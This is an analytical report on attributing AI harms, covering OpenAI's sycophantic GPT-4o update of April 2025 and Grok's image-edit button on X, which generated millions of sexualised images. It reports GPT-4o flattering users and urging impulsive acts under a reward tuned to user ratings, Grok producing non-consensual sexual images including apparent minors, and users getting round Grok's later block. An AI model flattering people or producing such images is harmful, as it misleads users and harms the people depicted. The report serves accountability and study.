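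A staged rollout gives better evidence about a new feature. The developer gives the feature to a random half of users and compares them with the rest over the same days. Suppose harmful requests made up 0.2% of all edits before a new button launched, and now make up 1% among users with the button and 0.3% among users without it. The button then accounts for 0.7 percentage points of the rise in the first group, and something that affected both groups, such as press coverage, accounts for the other 0.1.

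This comparison can understate the effect of a feature whose output is public. People without the button may see images made with it and type similar requests themselves, which raises the rate in both groups. Releasing the feature in some countries before others reduces the problem but leaves fewer independent groups to compare.

If the feature is already available to everyone, the developer can switch it off. If harm then falls quickly, and nothing else changed that day, this suggests that the feature was responsible. A small fall would not prove that the feature was harmless, because users may keep doing what they learned from it. Switching it off for a random half of users would be more informative, but a company could not justify leaving the other half with a feature that makes sexual images of children.

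### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI ran a randomised comparison before releasing one of its best-known faulty updates, a new version of GPT-4o that it rolled out in ChatGPT on 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version was noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

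OpenAI's update combined several changes intended to make better use of user feedback, memory and more recent data. One change was to reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which reward signals score a model's replies and the model learns to write the kinds that score well. OpenAI added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

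In a hypothetical example, someone asks a model for its opinion of a poor business plan, and the model can either criticize the plan honestly or praise it. The total reward is a weighted average of the main signal and users' ratings.

| Reply | Main signal | User ratings | Total if ratings count for 20% | Total if ratings count for 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest criticism | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.74 | 0.65 |
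| Praise | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.58 | 0.70 |

At the higher weight, training favours praise, although neither signal has changed its view of either reply. OpenAI did not publish its actual weights.

Before the launch, the new version did well on OpenAI's standard tests. The company also ran an A/B test, which compared the reactions of a small number of users who got the new version with those of other users, and the results suggested that people liked it. Some of the company's expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone than about sycophancy. OpenAI's launch process had no test for sycophancy. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly covered harm by malicious users and high-stakes subjects such as suicide and health. OpenAI went ahead because of the positive signals from users, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

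The A/B test gave good evidence about ratings, preferences and patterns of use, but a flattering model will do well on all three if people enjoy flattery. The test also relied partly on the same thumbs-up ratings that OpenAI had used in training, so it was poorly suited to revealing that those ratings rewarded the wrong behaviour.

The company monitored the new version for two days, and by Sunday 27 April it had concluded that something was wrong. Late that night, to reduce the damage quickly, it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

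The rollback is a good example of how switching models can help find a cause. The users and the app stayed largely the same while the model changed, so the update almost certainly caused the extra sycophancy. But OpenAI published no sycophancy rates from before, during or after the update, and the new system prompt makes it harder to tell how much the rollback itself helped.

Restoring the old version also reversed every part of the update at once, so it could not show which part mattered most. To test every combination of the three changes, OpenAI would have to compare eight versions of the model. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. It had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence of a broad effect. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately, which is a reason to test the combined update as well.

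This failure is hard to classify as a problem of users, capability or design. Users supplied the ratings, but they had no reason to think that approving of a reply would make ChatGPT flatter other people. The rating buttons are part of the product's design, and the fault was a tendency of the model rather than a capability.

In its first statement, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback, and promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. A few days later it announced broader changes to its launch process:

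- Problems with a model's behaviour, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, can block a launch even when the A/B test looks good.
- Launch tests include sycophancy.
- Some updates go first to volunteers who want to give feedback.
- OpenAI announces even subtle updates and describes their known limitations.

The last change also helps outsiders look for causes. OpenAI had not announced the April update proactively because it expected the effect to be subtle, so users who noticed a change in ChatGPT had little information to explain it. By the time it released GPT-5, OpenAI was also publishing sycophancy results from live traffic, which its April tests had lacked.

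The rollback removed the increase in sycophancy, but the earlier GPT-4o had problems too. Journalist Kashmir Hill's article about people sent "spiraling" by a chatbot's answers prompted Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) on sycophancy. A version live for less than a week can't explain delusions that developed over months. Long after the April update was gone, Kirgis and colleagues found that GPT-4o encouraged delusions much more than GPT-5 did.

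### Grok's edit button

Grok is a chatbot made by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which also owns the social platform X. Users can tag Grok's account in a public conversation on X to ask a question or request a picture. In late December 2025, X added a button that let users edit other people's images with Grok. It appeared in the app first and then on the web, according to Roboin's *X (Twitter) adds a button to edit other people’s images with Grok* (2025).

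The button worked on any public image on X. A user could press and hold the picture or click "Edit", type a change, and post the result as a reply. PiunikaWeb (2025) reported that the original poster received no notification. PetaPixel's *X Users Have the Power to Edit Any Image Without Permission* (2025) reported that the feature was on by default and that people could not opt out, and quoted a complaint about this from 24 December.

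*@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou, 2026) describes four steps that an abuser used to take to make and spread a fake sexual image of someone. The abuser had to find a suitable tool, obtain and upload a photo of the target, generate the image in private and then publish it somewhere else. On X, the tool and the photo were already in the same place, and Grok posted the image in a public reply as soon as it was made, so the abuser no longer had a private moment in which to reconsider.

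The button alone does not explain the surge in images that followed, because it had already been available for most of the nine days before the surge. On 31 December, Musk shared a Grok-generated picture of himself in a bikini. Grok's account had posted 311,762 images in the previous nine days and posted more than 4.4 million in the next nine, a 14-fold increase, as Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) reported for the New York Times in *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*.

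This timing suggests that Musk's post, the attention it received and users copying one another played a large part. The button may still have mattered, because publicity would probably have had less effect if making an image had taken more work. Users could also get images by tagging Grok's account, so the totals don't show how many came from the button. X could have learned more by comparing app users with web users during the few days when only the app had the button.

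### Four estimates of the sexualised share

Several groups estimated how much of Grok's output was sexual. AI Forensics published the earliest estimate, *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors*, on 5 January 2026. The New York Times and the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British non-profit, published theirs on 22 January. Fontana and colleagues at Delft University of Technology studied a later period.

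| Source | Period | What it examined | What it counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Forensics | 25 December to 1 January | More than 20,000 images | People in "minimal attire" | 53% |
| Conger and colleagues | 1 to 7 January | 525,000 images | Sexualised images of women | At least 41% |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | 29 December to about 8 January | 20,000 images chosen at random | Sexualised images of men, women or children | 65% |
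| Fontana and colleagues | 19 February to 27 March | 50,041 conversations in which Grok made an image | Explicit requests for sexualised images of real people that Grok fulfilled | About 3% |

The Center found 12,995 sexualised images in its sample, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. If the same share of the 4.6 million images that Grok posted in the period were sexualised, the total would be about 3 million. Sampling error for a random sample this large is less than one percentage point either way, so the definition of "sexualised" affects the estimate much more.

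That broad definition covered realistic pictures of people in sexual positions, in underwear or swimwear, or with sexual fluids, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*. The Center did not look at the requests behind the images, so its total could include pictures of invented people and pictures that users requested of themselves, as well as images made without consent. An AI tool sorted the images, which adds some labelling error.

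The Center also found 101 sexualised images of people who appeared to be children, which implies about 23,000 in total over 11 days. Because 101 is a small number, chance alone puts the range at roughly 19,000 to 28,000, and even the low end would be appalling. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) describes the figure as "at least" 23,000 images of child sexual abuse. That is stronger than the evidence supports, since 23,000 is a central estimate and the Center's definition includes swimwear, which may not meet the legal test.

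Conger and colleagues used one AI model to find images that contained women and another to judge whether those images were sexual, then checked a selection by hand. They applied the 41% share to all 4.4 million images from the nine days and estimated that 1.8 million were sexual images of women. Their estimate is lower than the Center's partly because it leaves out men and children, and they describe it as conservative.

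The AI Forensics figure comes from posts that mentioned Grok, according to Computer Weekly. The period it covers includes the first two days of the surge, which may have supplied most of the images, so the figure doesn't show that more than half of Grok's images were already revealing before the surge.

Fortune (2026) reported an even higher estimate, from research that classed 85% of Grok's images as sexualised. The research also found that the five other leading websites for sexualised deepfakes averaged 79 new undressing images an hour. Grok produced as many as 6,700 sexualised images an hour over one 24-hour period, according to *Undressed Images Spur Regulators*.

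### Why 65% to 3% is not a measured fall

One study put the sexualised share of Grok's images at 65% in January, and another put it at 3% by March, after X had restricted the feature. The studies counted different things, so comparing their figures can't show that the share fell by that much.

The Delft study counted a conversation only if the user explicitly asked for a sexualised image of a real person and Grok produced one. An AI model compared the request with the images before and after editing, and flagged 2,643 conversations, or 5.3% of the total. A researcher checked each one by hand and confirmed 1,526, or 3.05% of the total. Excluding the 57 confirmed conversations in which the user claimed to be the person pictured lowers the share to 2.94%.

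Suppose 650 of every 1,000 images in early January met the Center's definition. If 400 of them would also have met the Delft definition, the share meeting the Delft definition fell from 40% to 3%. If only 40 would have, it fell from 4% to 3%. Nobody has published how many of the early January images would have met the Delft definition, so the size of the drop is unknown.

The people making requests had also changed, because X had limited image generation through Grok's account to paying subscribers before the Delft study began. Fontana and colleagues could not retrieve the images from 1,436 conversations, and X may have removed some of those images for breaking its rules. This is a smaller problem, because even if all of those conversations had been abusive, the share of abusive conversations would have been about 5.8%.

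Fontana and colleagues say they can't tell whether the abuse became more or less common, because they have no comparable data from before the restrictions. To measure the change, someone would have to apply their definition to a sample of conversations from early January, including both the requests and the images.

The study shows that the abuse continued after the restrictions. It appeared throughout the five weeks, and on one day the share rose slightly above 6%. About 81% of the targets appeared to be women or girls. Roughly 23% seemed to be private individuals, though that figure is uncertain because the AI model identified people's public roles correctly only 52% of the time.

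The 1,526 abuse cases came from 839 users, and the nine most active users accounted for 20% of the cases. Suspending those nine accounts might have prevented some or all of those cases, but most users appeared only once in the sample.

### What X restricted, and when

X's response changed several times in less than two weeks.

| Date in 2026 | X's response | Factor most affected |
|---|---|---|
| 3 January | Warned that users who prompt Grok for illegal content could lose their accounts | Share of harmful requests |
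| 8 January | Limited image-making through Grok's account to paying subscribers | Number of uses |
| 14 January | Blocked Grok's account from editing real people into revealing clothing | Pass-through rate |

Some reports date the second step to 9 January. Conger and colleagues found that it significantly reduced the number of images, which is better evidence of a fall than any comparison of the percentages above. Paying users could still make the same request. Ashley St. Clair, a commentator who has a child with Musk, had found users turning her photos into explicit images. She told Fortune that the limit showed the company was doubling down.

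The third step was a block that applied to everyone, including subscribers. X's statement, quoted by DW, referred to "images of real people in revealing clothing such as bikinis". TechSpot noted reports that users could easily get around the block. A week later, Conger and colleagues found that Grok largely ignored requests for bikinis but still put women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits.

The Delft results fit that pattern. Only 5% of the abusive conversations asked for a bikini or other swimwear, while 54% asked for a sexualised outfit, such as a bunny suit or a maid's costume. Many users asked for several small changes, such as opening two buttons or making a dress transparent. A filter that looks for nudity or particular words would miss many of these requests. But the study has no earlier data, so it can't show that users switched to these requests because of the block.

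On 14 January X also began blocking users from generating such images in places where they are illegal. Because the block applies only in some countries, X could estimate its effect by comparing them with the rest. Suppose harmful images fell from 40 to 10 per 1,000 where the block applied and from 40 to 30 per 1,000 elsewhere. The block would then account for about 20 of the 30 fewer images per 1,000, assuming that both groups of countries would otherwise have followed the same trend. X has the data for this analysis but has not published one.

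None of the January restrictions covered Grok's separate app and website, where people could still make sexual images in private. Some of the abuse may have moved there, in which case a fall on X would overstate the overall fall in harm. However, images made by anyone who switched were no longer automatically posted in public. Engadget reported that 29% of the sexualised images of children in the Center's sample were still accessible on X on 15 January, after the restrictions.

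### Who or what caused it?

X held the people who wrote the prompts responsible for the child sexual abuse material (CSAM) that Grok generated. Its statement of 3 January offered no apology for how Grok worked, according to Ars Technica's *X blames users for Grok-generated CSAM; no fixes announced* (2026). Fatimah (2026) reported in *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images* that a post from Grok's own account had mentioned "lapses in safeguards". The chatbot may have generated that text itself, so it may not have been an admission by xAI. On 14 January, X said it had zero tolerance for child sexual exploitation and non-consensual nudity.

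Users asked for these images, often in large numbers. Reuters counted 102 attempts to put people in bikinis during ten minutes on 2 January, according to DW. In the midpoint calculation, a surge like this would count as a rise in requests. But a feature that X built, and publicity from the company's owner, had made the requests easier and more popular. Without them, users' interest in images would not have grown 14-fold within a few days.

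Capability was necessary too, since a model that produced crude fakes would have attracted less interest. But it can't be the main explanation, because websites dedicated to undressing people in photos also had capable models and produced far fewer images. Part of the difference is scale, since X has a much larger audience than those sites, but that still points to the decision to put the tool inside a large social platform.

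The safeguards were also weak. Vergnolle cites reporting that Grok's safety team had only two or three people for most of 2025, while Grok had an estimated 83.5 million monthly users by the end of that year. She argues that xAI removed its guardrails or never built them, for speed, edginess and market value. X's introduction of a block within two weeks of the surge showed that the safeguards had been weak, but there is less evidence for xAI's motives.

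Most plausibly, the product's design and weak safeguards made mass abuse possible, and publicity triggered it. Estimating the contribution of each would require X's internal data, which outsiders have struggled to get. Fontana and colleagues applied for data under the EU's Digital Services Act in late 2025, and X refused. The researchers instead collected public posts through ten research accounts, which probably broke X's rules. Marsh reports in *Sexualized images on X* that AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit that studies automated systems, also says X blocked its research. Musk sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate in 2023 over earlier research on X. A court dismissed the case, and an appeal was pending in January 2026.

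### Investigations and lawsuits

Regulators ask whether the company assessed the risk and took reasonable steps to reduce it, so they do not need to divide the blame between users, the model and the design.

Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, contacted X on 5 January and opened a formal investigation under the Online Safety Act on 12 January. Ofcom's *Investigation into X, and scope of the Online Safety Act* (2026) explains that it could not investigate the illegal images made in Grok's separate app. The Act covers images that users can share with one another on a service, but generally not those a chatbot makes for one person without searching the web. It does cover pornography made this way, but requires only age checks for it. If the same model made the same illegal image on X and in the app, Ofcom could therefore act only on X. The UK's data protection regulator, which has different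 powers, opened an investigation into both X and xAI on 3 February.

In October, Ofcom narrowed its case to X's duties on illegal content. It had found that accounts that had not proved their age could access some pornography on X. Ofcom said this problem was not directly related to Grok, and X fixed it. According to Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), the case was still open on 14 October, and Ofcom had not decided whether X had broken the law. The maximum fine is £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

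The European Commission opened its own investigation on 26 January under the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to identify and reduce the risks their services create. The investigation was still pending in early December, according to Vergnolle. She found that none of X's three annual risk reports had assessed Grok, although it was built into the platform. The reports therefore couldn't show the danger of combining Grok with a public feed. One rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item".

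California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced an investigation hours before X's 14 January restrictions, according to Newser's *X Limits Grok After Backlash Over Deepfakes*. Authorities in India and Malaysia also opened inquiries. French prosecutors suspect Musk of encouraging the controversy to inflate X's value, according to a Le Monde report that Vergnolle cites. If they are right, Musk deliberately encouraged the publicity that drove the surge.

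Plaintiffs suing xAI blame other parts of the product. One complaint alleges that the company failed to use "industry-standard guardrails", and a suit reported in September accuses it of training Grok on child sexual abuse material. If true, the first would be a fault in the safeguards and the second a fault in the model's training data.

Lawmakers have also acted against users and products. Creating an intimate image of someone without their consent, or asking for one, has been a crime in the UK since 6 February 2026. An EU ban on AI tools that undress people began to apply in the first week of December. Vergnolle doubts that new rules are the best answer when the Commission has yet to enforce the ones it already had.
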